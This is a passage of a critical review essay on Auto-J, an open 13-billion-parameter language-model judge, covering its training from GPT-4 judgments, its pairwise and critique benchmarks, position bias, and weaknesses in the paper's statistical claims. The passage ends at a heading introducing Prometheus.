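# Junlong Li and the Auto-J authors' case for open language-model judges

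## Why the Auto-J authors wanted an open judge that explains itself

Auto-J is a large language model that grades other language models' answers and explains its verdicts in writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, offered it as an open alternative to GPT-4, the commercial OpenAI model that was then the usual choice for this grading. Anyone can download and run Auto-J. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a compressed version fits in about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to the project's code repository (GAIR-NLP, 2023).

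Junlong Li, Shichao Sun, Weizhe Yuan, Run-Ze Fan, Hai Zhao and Pengfei Liu wrote the paper. Li, the first author, worked at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR). Li and colleagues posted the preprint on 9 October 2023, and ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published the paper in 2024. The paper does not distinguish Li's own view from the group's.

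"Alignment" in the title means how well an answer fits what people want from it, which is broader than safety. The authors' criteria for ordinary writing requests include harmlessness, accuracy, grammar, richness of detail and whether the answer followed every instruction.

### Grading without an answer key

For years, researchers graded machine-written text by comparing it with text a person had written for the same task. BLEU, a 2002 measure for machine translation, counts how many of the machine's short word sequences also occur in the human translation. ROUGE, from 2004, does something similar for summaries. Both depend on good answers resembling one another, as translations of a single sentence roughly do.

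For most things people ask a chatbot, a good answer needn't share much wording with a reference text. One test question from 2023 asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Two excellent posts might have few phrases in common, and a dull one that happened to share more wording with the reference text would outscore them both. Word overlap also doesn't measure whether the sentences start with A. In practice there is usually no reference text, because nobody has written a model answer to the user's request.

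The alternative is to ask another language model how good the answer is. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this practice LLM-as-a-judge and made the first systematic study of it. The judge has two main ways of working. In pairwise comparison, it sees one query with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-response evaluation, it sees one answer and scores it, in their case from 1 to 10. They instruct the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and to write a short explanation before its verdict.

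Pairwise comparison and single-answer scoring both have drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ranking 6 models takes 15 comparisons and ranking 50 takes 1,225. Scoring answers one at a time avoids that, but it can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to change more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed.

### How well GPT-4 judged in 2023

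To test whether such verdicts match human ones, Zheng and colleagues built two collections of human preferences. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the answer they prefer. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month, and the team tested their judges on a sample of 3,000.

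They ran GPT-4 on each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. The table gives the share of votes on which two judges agreed (the MT-Bench rows are for the first turn). The middle column includes ties, and verdicts that flipped with the order count as ties. The last column excludes all ties, including those flipped verdicts.

| Judges compared | With ties | Without ties |
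|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an MT-Bench expert | 66% | 85% |
| Two MT-Bench experts | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a Chatbot Arena user | 64% | 87% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4's 85% agreement with experts made LLM-as-a-judge respectable because the experts agreed with each other less often. By this measure, GPT-4 was as good a stand-in for an expert as a second expert. But the 85% leaves out ties, which cuts the comparisons from 1,343 to 859 and removes mostly close calls. Agreement also ranged from about 70% when the competing models were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much stronger.

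The human agreement figure is also easier for a judge to match than it seems. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge who votes A agrees with two of the three voters. For this reason the authors also measured how often individual experts agreed with the majority vote, and they treat that rate as the ceiling for any judge. It was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 came close to the ceiling when ties were excluded but fell 15 points short when they were included.

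Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, was a more obvious defect. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and then asked each judge to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46.2% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%. This is a harsh test, because a person might not be able to tell the answers apart either. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent in 98.8% of cases.

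The gap between GPT-4 and its rivals explains why the field relied on this one model. Another test used 23 answers padded by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 21 times, while GPT-4 did so only twice.

Zheng and colleagues did not want to depend on GPT-4 either. They listed an open judge among their future directions, and in an appendix they tried to make one out of Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot of the same size as Auto-J. Before they trained it to judge, it gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped at most 16.2% of the time, and it often failed to state a verdict in a usable form. After training on 20,000 Arena votes, its consistency rose to 65.0%, the same as GPT-4's, and it agreed with Arena users on 56.8% of votes with ties and 85.5% without. On clear-cut pairs, a small open model nearly matched GPT-4 within months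 of GPT-4's release. They achieved this by having it choose among three labels (A, B or tie), so it gave no reasons.

### The three demands

Li and colleagues asked three things of an evaluation method.

- **Generality.** It should work across the wide range of things people really ask for, without a reference answer.
- **Flexibility.** It should handle both pairwise comparison and single-response evaluation. Developers need comparisons when they train a reward model (a model that gives an answer a single number and is used to steer training), and they usually need verdicts on single answers when they test a finished system.
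- **Interpretability.** It should give written reasons with its verdict. The authors call such a written account a critique, and they expect critiques to make verdicts more reliable and to let people take part in the evaluation. Their use of the word has nothing to do with inspecting a model's internal workings.

GPT-4 already met all three demands, at least to some degree. It could judge nearly anything, either by assessing a single answer or by comparing two, and it could explain its judgments, which Zheng and colleagues had listed among the main benefits of LLM judges. The demands are therefore criticisms of the old metrics and of the open judges that existed by autumn 2023. PandaLM compared pairs of answers but gave only brief explanations. Shepherd wrote critiques of single answers but did not compare them. Li and colleagues also objected that some of these judges were trained on narrow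 data, such as synthetic instructions, online forums or older language-processing datasets.

Li and colleagues also complained that the tests for judges drew on too few queries. MT-Bench has 80, FairEval reuses the 80 from an earlier benchmark, and PandaLM's 999 test pairs come from 252 instructions. Auto-J sorts requests into 58 types, called scenarios, so 80 queries would average fewer than two per scenario. I think the complaint is fair for those sets, but it doesn't fit everything available at the time. The LLMEval² test set had 2,553 samples, and Chatbot Arena had more than 30,000 queries from real users. Li and colleagues took much of their own data from Arena and added the sorting by scenario.

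### The case against renting a judge

What they held against GPT-4 was that it was expensive and that nobody outside OpenAI could see or fix what was behind the API, the paid interface through which researchers send it requests. In the same week Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, released another open 13-billion-parameter judge and gave nearly the same reasons: closed source, uncontrolled changes of version and prohibitive cost. They went further on one point, objecting that a for-profit company would control what counts as a fair evaluation. (Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, though they had too little data to call this self-preference.)

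Kim and colleagues estimated that a team with four variants of a model, each in four sizes, would pay over $2,000 to have GPT-4 grade all 16 models on 1,000 items each. That is 16,000 judgments at about 12.5 cents each. The Auto-J repository has a record of one real call, in which GPT-4 criticised a five-day travel plan for France at a cost of 4.73 cents, so the estimate is at least in the right range.

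Zheng and colleagues paid their experts $20 for 20 questions with two votes each, or 50 cents a vote, which is four times the price of a GPT-4 judgment. GPT-4's cost matters only for teams that grade repeatedly, e.g. at every stage of training. Ten rounds of the example above would cost $20,000, and correcting for position bias doubles the number of calls. This was a real obstacle for a university group in 2023, but the argument holds only as long as prices stay that high.

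The argument about hidden changes is better, and it has held up. Months before Auto-J appeared, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the study, objected that the test had included only primes, and that the older model mostly guessed "prime" while the newer one mostly guessed "composite". On that reading, GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its ability had not. The distinction matters little to someone using GPT-4 as a judge, because a judge has to follow instructions, and the two versions followed them differently. When asked to reason step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote 4.

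Kim and colleagues' results show that the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 clearly graded somewhat differently. When the June version scored the same MT-Bench answers twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.952 (1 would be perfect agreement). The March version's scores had a correlation of 0.857 with the June version's, and ordinary randomness explains only some of the shortfall from 1.

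OpenAI did give these versions dated names, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, so researchers could request the same one each time. This weakens the complaint, but relying on dated names has two problems. The first is that a dated name may not guarantee a fixed model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o as the evaluator. The quantity it measured averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Its authors checked that the procedure and model name were the same and concluded that OpenAI had changed the model without announcing it. They acknowledge that this is a single case, and the run of exact zeros makes me wonder whether there was a fault somewhere else.

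There is no doubt about the other problem, which is that companies retire old models. Zheng and colleagues warned that their printed examples, which came from gpt-4-0314, might not be reproducible with later versions. OpenAI shut that model down on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations*. The same source set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, which Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both used in their comparisons. By November OpenAI no longer listed gpt-4-0613 among upcoming shutdowns, so it has presumably gone. Without a special arrangement with the company, nobody can now rerun the GPT-4 half of the 2023 experiments. A downloaded copy of Auto-J will still run, but GAIR-NLP warns that the compressed version may behave differently from the original, so researchers have to record which one they used.

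### What openness cannot settle

These points about reproducibility and control hold whether or not Auto-J judges well, because no company can alter or withdraw a judge once a researcher has its weights. Openness doesn't make the judge's standards independent of GPT-4, since Auto-J learned to write its verdicts from examples that GPT-4 had produced. Whether Auto-J picks the answers people prefer and writes useful critiques has to be measured.

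The claim about critiques deserves more suspicion, because a fluent explanation can accompany a bad verdict. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 wrote fluent but contradictory explanations when comparing the same two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred answer A as more detailed and better organised when A came first, but preferred B, also as more detailed, when B came first.

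A judge's explanation can change people's minds. When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's reasoning. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. That may be true, but a persuasive wrong explanation would also have changed votes, and the experiment had no independent check on whether the expert or GPT-4 was right.

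## Tests against human choices between two answers

Li and colleagues built their pairwise judge from pairs of answers that people had already compared. They had GPT-4 write a reasoned comparison of each pair and discarded every comparison in which GPT-4's choice differed from the human's. Then they trained a smaller open model, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B-chat, to write the remaining comparisons.

### How Auto-J learned to compare

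The 58 scenarios fall into eight groups: summarisation, exam questions, code, rewriting, creative writing, functional writing (emails, recipes, legal documents), general communication (advice, planning, chitchat) and language-processing tasks such as translation. Li and colleagues wrote 332 criteria for them by hand. For "planning", a good answer makes its objectives, tasks and timeline clear, proposes steps that are realistic given the resources, and covers details such as logistics and budget. Headings and bullet points also count in its favour. The team abandoned the weights it had given the criteria, but the files in its repository still list them, with layout at 5 and feasibility at 4.

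The queries and answers came from six public collections of human preferences. Chatbot Arena supplied 2,801 of the final 3,436 pairs, so most of the queries came from real users. A classifier sorted the queries into scenarios. GPT-4 then received each query, its two answers and the criteria for its scenario. It was told to name only the criteria that separated the answers, add any other factors that mattered for the query, and finish with a verdict of 1, 2 or tie. For exam-type questions, it had to work out its own answer first.

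Discarding the disagreements kept many of GPT-4's mistakes out of the training data, but it probably also removed many close calls. Ties make up only 7% of the training pairs, compared with 27% of the test pairs. A judge that never declared a tie could score at most 73% on the test.

The training data are also uneven across scenarios. Li and colleagues stopped collecting at 100 pairs per scenario, and more than 20 scenarios reached that limit. Another 18 have fewer than 20 pairs each, including code simplification, which has one.

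Auto-J's input leaves out the criteria that GPT-4 was given. Li and colleagues included them in early experiments, but the resulting judges often just paraphrased them. So they removed the criteria and kept the judgments that GPT-4 had written using them. To reproduce those judgments, the model has to learn which qualities matter for which kind of request. Auto-J is also simpler to use this way because nobody has to classify a query first, but the standard input has no place for a user's own criteria.

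To reduce position bias, the Auto-J authors included every training pair twice, the second time with the answers swapped and the labels in the written judgment changed to match. The first and second answers already won almost equally often (1,594 times against 1,596), so a model could not have gained by always choosing one position. Swapping also trains the model to prefer the same answer in either position.

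### The results

The test has 24 pairs for each scenario, or 1,392 in all. Most came from the same collections as the training data, though Li and colleagues excluded the pairs they had trained on. When a scenario had too few labelled pairs, they took extra queries from ShareGPT, a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations, or from a list they had brainstormed with ChatGPT's help. They had two randomly chosen models answer each of these queries and labelled the results by hand.

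Each judge saw every pair in both orders. It earned credit only if it gave the same verdict both times and that verdict matched the human label. This is stricter than the MT-Bench rule, which treats a flipped verdict as a tie, so the two sets of agreement figures are not comparable. (The looser rule is still in use: *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) also counts inconsistent pairs as ties.)

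The table gives, in per cent, agreement with the human label, consistency after the swap, and agreement divided by consistency. The last two rows are calculated for comparison.

| Judge | Agreement | Consistency | Agreement when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3 | 85.9 | 73 |
| Auto-J | 55.0 | 83.4 | 66 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 46.1 | 69.9 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 42.7 | 62.4 | 68 |
| Claude-2 | 42.6 | 63.4 | 67 |
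| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 29.8 | 48.6 | 61 |
| Always answering "tie" | 26.8 | 100 | 27 |
| Random guessing | 11.1 | 33.3 | 33 |

LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the model that Auto-J started from, agreed with people barely more often than a judge that always answers "tie". After training on a few thousand examples, Auto-J agreed with people more often than a model five times its size, but it still trailed GPT-4 by 7.3 points, or 102 pairs.

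Li and colleagues slightly overstate the result. They write that in every group of scenarios, Auto-J agrees with human choices significantly more often than every other judge except GPT-4 does, but their own figures for exam questions contradict this.

| Group | Pairs | GPT-4 | Auto-J | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 72 | 61.1 | 45.8 | 33.3 |
| Exam questions | 72 | 51.4 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
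| Code | 120 | 68.3 | 47.5 | 36.7 |
| Rewriting | 120 | 58.3 | 49.2 | 32.5 |
| Creative writing | 216 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 48.2 |
| Functional writing | 240 | 67.9 | 61.7 | 40.4 |
| General communication | 288 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 47.6 |
| Language-processing tasks | 264 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 45.8 |

Auto-J had no advantage on exam questions. ChatGPT led by only one pair (29 against 28), which is too small a gap to show that it was better. Auto-J's result is plausible because judging a maths answer mostly requires doing the maths, and a few thousand examples of judging would not teach a 13-billion-parameter model much maths.

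In the revised preprint of December 2023, the source of the figures above, Auto-J beat GPT-4 only in general communication, by eight pairs out of 288. In the version that Li and colleagues published at ICLR, GPT-4 leads in that group by 58.3% to 58.0%. The overall scores barely differ between the versions (Auto-J has 54.8% in the ICLR one), but some group scores differ a lot. Auto-J's agreement on code is 47.5% in the preprint and 59.2% at ICLR, a gap of 14 pairs out of 120. According to the repository, the code that extracts verdicts changed slightly, but that doesn't obviously explain a gap that large. The leading judges rank the same overall in both versions, but the group figures are too unstable to support claims about what Auto-J is best at.

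### How much of the lead is consistency

Auto-J beat ChatGPT by 12.3 points, but much of that lead comes from Auto-J changing its verdict less often when the answers swap places. When each model gave the same verdict in both orders, ChatGPT matched the human label 68% of the time and Auto-J 66%.

Each judge is consistent on a different set of pairs, which complicates this comparison. ChatGPT's set is smaller and may contain a larger share of easy cases. If ChatGPT had been consistent as often as Auto-J, its set would have included another 21% of the test. If it had matched people on those extra pairs at its usual rate of 68%, its score would have risen to about 57%, above Auto-J's. If the extra pairs were so hard that it could only guess among the three labels, its score would have been about 50%. On these assumptions, consistency accounts for at least 7 points of Auto-J's 12-point lead,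 and possibly all of it.

A later test on the same data also supports this. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) removed the ties and measured how often each judge picked the answer people preferred. Auto-J scored 76.6% and the same version of ChatGPT scored 72.1%, so Auto-J's lead shrank to 4.5 points. Removing the ties also changes the task, so inconsistency may not be the only reason the lead shrank.

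Consistency is still worth having. Someone who uses ChatGPT as a judge and tries both orders of the answers gets no usable verdict on more than a third of the pairs, compared with a sixth for Auto-J. Without that check, many verdicts would depend on the order. It's less clear how much of the improvement came from the swapped training pairs, because the paper's ablations (retraining with one ingredient removed) don't include a version without them.

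Newer and much stronger models still show position bias. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) tested three recent models as judges on pairs of answers in random order. All three favoured the second answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time, while people chose it almost exactly half the time. Judging by explicit criteria doesn't remove the bias. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a judge compared answers to coding requests one criterion at a time, and about 34% of its judgments failed a check that swapped the answers.

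### Broad coverage, thin evidence per scenario

The test covers far more kinds of request than the tests Li and colleagues had criticised, but it has only 24 pairs per scenario. If a judge's true agreement rate is 55%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) on a single scenario is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 24), or about 10 points, so the judge could easily score anywhere from 35% to 75%. Over all 1,392 pairs the standard error is 1.3 points, so the overall gaps between GPT-4, Auto-J and ChatGPT are much too large to be due to chance.

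The test can therefore show that a judge does well across a broad mix of requests, but not that it is good at a particular kind, such as legal documents. Li and colleagues would have needed about 275 pairs per scenario, or 16,000 in total, to bring the standard error for each scenario down to 3 points. That was too many for a team labelling part of the data by hand.

Because every scenario has the same number of comparisons, the overall score of 55.0% is an average over types of request. Topic modelling (finding the main themes of a text) counts as much as explaining something to a user, though people ask chatbots for explanations far more often. A developer whose users mostly want help with code would have to give the code results more weight, and those are among the figures that changed most between versions of the paper.

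The test has remained in use. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) introduced an open judge with 8 billion parameters and reported a score of 57.6% for it. GPT-4o-mini got 62.5%, and SFR, a judge of the same size as Selene Mini, got 60.3%. These scores may follow a different rule for ties and answer order, so they can't be compared directly with Auto-J's 55.0%. Oddly, Selene Mini also beat the full-size GPT-4o, so GPT-4o did worse than its own smaller version. Either the test no longer separates strong judges well, or small differences in set-up affect scores more than ability does.

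The labels may be part of the problem. More than a quarter of the pairs are ties, and people often disagree about whether two answers are equally good, as the MT-Bench experts did. A perfect score is probably impossible, and without several labels per pair it's hard to tell how much higher GPT-4 could have scored.

### Whether explanations improve the verdict

Li and colleagues tested what the written reasons contributed by training a second model on the same pairs to output only the verdict. It scored 55.0%. Their text reports 54.8% for Auto-J, but the table in the same preprint reports 55.0%, so the two models differ by two test pairs at most. A reward model they trained on the same training pairs scored 54.5%.

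They conclude that Auto-J loses no accuracy by explaining its verdicts, and the results support that. It gains none either, even though it writes its reasons before its verdict, so the reasons could have improved the decision. The verdict-only model also lacked Auto-J's training on single answers. In principle, a benefit from explanations could have cancelled out a cost from learning two tasks at once, but nothing in the results suggests this.

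Li and colleagues later added four reward models from other teams to the repository's leaderboard. The best, Moss-RM, reached 54.3%, and the lowest reached 51.1%. The test helps these models in two ways. They score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect them. Li and colleagues also searched for the cut-off that worked best for each model when deciding whether two scores were close enough to count as a tie. Even so, someone who only wanted to know which answer people would prefer had little reason in 2023 to choose Auto-J over a good reward model.

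In one of the paper's examples, Auto-J reached the right verdict but gave some poor reasons for it. A user asks for an email telling the family about flights booked for Thanksgiving. In the first draft, the writer is "thrilled to share some exciting news"; in the second, which is plainer, the writer asks whether to bring anything. Auto-J chose the second, matching the human label, while ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-13B-chat chose the first. Auto-J correctly cited the second email's question about the family's plans. But it also called the gushing first email "more formal and serious", and it praised the second for giving the arrival and departure dates, which are in both.

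Later work suggests that the benefit of explanations depends on how the judge learns to write them, and that explaining first doesn't always improve its decisions. Auto-J learned by imitating GPT-4's text. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, the judge instead wrote its own pairs of contrasting judgments and was trained towards the better one in each pair. It beat a reward model trained on the same preferences. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that when judges compared two answers, skipping the written reasoning reduced the most extreme cases of position bias.

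Auto-J's small training set may also have held it back. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, trained judges on 680,000 examples, nearly 200 times Auto-J's 3,436 pairs. Their training tasks included writing critiques as well as reaching verdicts. Auto-J's result shows that a few thousand imitated explanations don't improve verdicts, but it doesn't rule out that explanations can.

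### What "real-world" covers

Li and colleagues call their scenarios "real-world", which is reasonable compared with tests built on 80 invented questions. But they kept only English queries, and they used only the first turn of each conversation, so the test can't show whether Auto-J detects that a chatbot has contradicted itself or failed to follow an instruction from three messages earlier. They also filled gaps in some of the rarer scenarios with brainstormed queries, which did not come from users.

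The classifier that sorted queries into scenarios was also right on only 72.6% of its own test queries, so more than a quarter may have been put in the wrong scenario. In training, these errors would have given GPT-4 the wrong criteria, though it was told to ignore any that didn't suit the query. In the test, they make the results for individual scenarios even less reliable.

To test whether Auto-J could handle unfamiliar requests, Li and colleagues retrained it without eight of the scenarios, one from each group. Its agreement with human choices on those eight fell from 56.8% to 55.7%, a difference of about two pairs of answers, and fell by a similar amount on the scenarios they kept. When they instead removed all 11 language-processing scenarios, agreement on those fell from 57.6% to 54.9%.

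This is good evidence that Auto-J doesn't need training examples of every kind of request, so the scenarios with few examples are less worrying. It also suggests that much of what the model learned was general, so sorting requests into 58 types may have mattered less than the paper implies. But the held-out queries came largely from the same collections as the training data, where the same kinds of users voted on many of the same chatbots. If Auto-J had partly learned the tastes of Chatbot Arena's voters, this experiment would not have shown it.

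## Tests of written critiques and scores, with Prometheus

Human choices set the correct answers in the pairwise test. For Auto-J's other task, critiquing and scoring single answers, Li and colleagues relied on GPT-4 to write the training examples and do most of the marking.

### How Auto-J learned to criticise

They took 960 queries from Chatbot Arena, each with one answer, and balanced them across the scenarios. When they gave GPT-4 the scenario's criteria, as they had for pairs, its critiques followed the list too closely. So they called GPT-4 three times per answer. In the first two calls, they asked it for a critique covering only shortcomings, once with the criteria and once without. In the third, it merged the two critiques and added a score from 1 to 10.

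One of the 960 answers is the French travel plan, which was supposed to cover five days but stops after four. Both critiques noted the missing day. The critique written without criteria also objected that the journey from Paris to the Riviera would use up much of day four, while the one written with criteria asked instead for a budget and more creativity, both of which are on the list of criteria for planning. The merged critique kept all of these points and gave the plan a score of 5.

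Human labels had filtered out many of GPT-4's mistakes on pairs, but the 960 single answers had no such labels, so the mistakes stayed in. The scores are also harsh, averaging about 4.2. Only 34 of the answers got 7 or more, so Auto-J had almost no examples of a very good answer to learn from.

### The critique test

Li and colleagues sampled four pairs of answers per scenario and kept the one in each pair that people had liked less, which gave 232 answers. A referee compared Auto-J's critique of each answer with a rival model's and chose the more correct, comprehensive and specific one, or neither. GPT-4 refereed with the critiques in shuffled order, and four graduate students judged them under the same instructions. The table gives Auto-J's wins, ties and losses. SelFee is an earlier open model for writing critiques.

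| Rival | GPT-4 as referee | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126 / 2 / 104 | 107 / 41 / 84 |
| ChatGPT | 171 / 5 / 56 | 117 / 72 / 43 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 196 / 2 / 34 | 114 / 80 / 38 |
| WizardLM-13B | 187 / 7 / 38 | 130 / 74 / 28 |
| Vicuna-13B | 180 / 1 / 51 | 160 / 48 / 24 |
| SelFee | 218 / 1 / 13 | 182 / 28 / 22 |

On the project's leaderboard, GPT-4 compares each model's critiques with ChatGPT's. Li and colleagues report that Auto-J's critiques won 73.7% of these comparisons and GPT-4's won 58.2%.

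The students preferred Auto-J to ChatGPT in only 50% of cases, mainly because they called a tie in 31%, compared with 2% for GPT-4. Li and colleagues suggest that Auto-J's clear structure leads GPT-4 to pay less attention to the content, while people read closely enough to notice how similar two critiques are. This is a frank admission, since GPT-4 judged the leaderboard. Without ties, Auto-J's win rate against ChatGPT is about the same with both judges (75% with GPT-4, 73% with the students), but its win rate against LLaMA-2-13B-chat is 85% with GPT-4 and 75% with the students.

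The paper also describes Auto-J's lead over GPT-4 as significant, which is too strong. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 107 to 84 about one time in ten. The lead comes from two groups of scenarios, functional writing and general communication, where the students preferred Auto-J by 62 to 17. In the other scenarios, they preferred GPT-4 by 67 to 45, including 8 to 2 on exam questions.

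GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because it got the short prompt that Auto-J uses, with no criteria and no instruction to list only faults. Auto-J had learned from critiques that GPT-4 wrote in three steps, with both the criteria and the instruction. A fairer reading is that a small model can learn to reproduce much of what a large model does with an elaborate prompt, which is useful but less surprising than a small model outperforming the one it learned from.

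### Specific critiques can be false

The paper showcases Auto-J's critique of an answer about grilling salmon. The answer, which received a score of 5, says to use medium-high heat, cook the fish skin-side down for 5–7 minutes until it flakes easily with a fork, then flip it and cook for another 3–4 minutes. The critique lists the absence of specific temperatures or cooking times as a main shortcoming. The complaint about temperature is fair, but the critique itself quotes both cooking times. It also claims that the answer doesn't properly explain how to tell when the salmon is done, though the answer includes the fork test.

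GPT-4's critique of the same answer was short and mild. It correctly noted that the answer covers heat, timing and doneness, and suggested adding tips on choosing the fish. The human judge preferred Auto-J's critique. Li and colleagues present the example as a success because Auto-J's critique takes account of a novice cook's needs. The example also shows that a judge can prefer a critique with a long list of specific faults even when the answer doesn't have some of them.

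*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with Junlong Li as second author, measured this problem by splitting each critique into its smallest separate claims. Precision is the share of those claims that are factual. Recall is the share of a reference critique's points that the critique covers, and F1 combines the two. GPT-4 wrote the reference critiques and did the checking. On claims of this kind, GPT-4 matched people's factuality labels 88–89% of the time, about as often as another person did.

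| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 76.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
| UltraCM | 73.6 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| People | 83.2 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| SelFee | 69.6 | 51.1 | 54.2 |

Auto-J came first overall because of its recall, but nearly a quarter of its claims were false. It has an advantage on recall because GPT-4 wrote both the reference critiques and the text that Auto-J learned to imitate. People also cover fewer of the reference points because they write shorter critiques, with about three claims each against eight for the models. Precision is a better guide to whether a reader can trust a given complaint, and Auto-J's precision is lower than that of both people and GPT-3.5.

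The same paper gives a reason to distrust the earlier critique test. When GPT-4 scored model-written critiques directly, its scores had a correlation of 0.39 with scores built from human labels. Checking the critiques claim by claim raised the correlation to 0.89. Sun and colleagues also found that the claim-by-claim method, even when run on open models, picked the better of two critiques more often than GPT-4 did by comparing them directly. The earlier test had used GPT-4's direct comparisons to judge Auto-J's critiques.

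Recent judges have a similar weakness. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three model judges rated explanations of why a request had been denied. Asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84–89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings hardly separated explanations that would lead to a successful request from those that wouldn't (0.56–0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). One judge reached 0.97 when asked directly whether changing the facts an explanation named would get the request allowed. A vague question about correctness, like the one in the Auto-J test, seems to produce uninformative ratings.

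### What the scores measure

To test the scores, Li and colleagues had two small chatbots write 32 answers to each of 116 queries. Each judge picked the answer it scored highest, and GPT-4 graded that answer out of 10. The researchers also measured how well each judge's scores correlated with GPT-4's on 1,993 of the picked answers.

| Judge | Picks from LLaMA-2-chat-7B | Picks from Vicuna-7B | Correlation with GPT-4 |
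|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 8.34 | 7.97 | 0.57 |
| Reward model trained on Auto-J's pairs | 8.42 | 7.94 | 0.39 |
| Open-Assistant reward model | 8.25 | 7.66 | 0.36 |
| SteamSHP | 7.84 | 7.66 | 0.13 |
| ChatGPT | 8.14 | 7.32 | 0.06 |

Auto-J beat every outside judge, clearly on Vicuna's answers and narrowly on LLaMA-2's. With only eight answers to choose from, though, it was about level with Open-Assistant's model (7.49 against 7.51 on Vicuna). Li and colleagues' own reward model did about as well as Auto-J. Auto-J often gives several answers the same score, and ties go to the answer the chatbot was most likely to write, so the choice doesn't depend on the scores alone.

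Auto-J ranked whole models almost exactly as GPT-4 did, despite the modest correlation of 0.57. Li and colleagues averaged Auto-J's scores for each of 53 open models on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that GPT-4 judged. The resulting ranking had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.97 with GPT-4's.

Both figures can be true because averaging reduces error. If a single score is typically off by 1.5 points for reasons specific to that answer, the typical error in an average over n answers is 1.5/√n, or 0.075 points for 400 answers. The 53 averages run from 4.29 to 5.69, so errors that small rarely change the order. The leaderboard also mixes very weak models with strong ones, whereas the 1,993 answers varied less in quality because each had been some judge's top choice.

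Auto-J's ranking matches GPT-4's less well when models are close in quality. The correlation, calculated from the published ranks, falls to 0.86 among GPT-4's top twenty models and 0.71 among its top ten. Averaging also does not remove a bias that affects every answer from a model. LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the model that Auto-J started from, rose the most, from 17th in GPT-4's ranking to 10th in Auto-J's. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 30th to 24th. These rises could be chance, but they are also consistent with a bias towards Auto-J's own model family.

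The deeper problem is that these tests are circular. They all measure how closely Auto-J matches GPT-4, the model it is meant to replace and whose scores it learned from. A judge that copied GPT-4's mistakes would do better than one that corrected them. A judge can also be useful without matching GPT-4 closely. The reward model's scores resembled GPT-4's much less than Auto-J's did, but its picks were about as good as Auto-J's, even by GPT-4's own grades.

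Another of the paper's examples shows that GPT-4's grades can be far off. A user in Kansas writes that an ex-partner is claiming a share of a house that the user bought alone. From 32 answers, Auto-J picked one that refers to the house "you purchased together". GPT-4 gave that answer 9 out of 10, although it gets the central fact of the dispute wrong.

The students' comparisons of critiques are the only human check on this half of Auto-J's work, and the paper doesn't compare the model's scores with people's. Human labels have limits too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that a predictor that reads only the surface form of two answers reproduces 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. They instead made small edits to scientific claims and had people decide which edits should change the verdict, so the test doesn't reward a judge for resembling another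 model. Seven judges kept their verdict on about 95% of the edits that shouldn't matter, but changed it on only 32% of those that should.

### Prometheus and the user's own rubric

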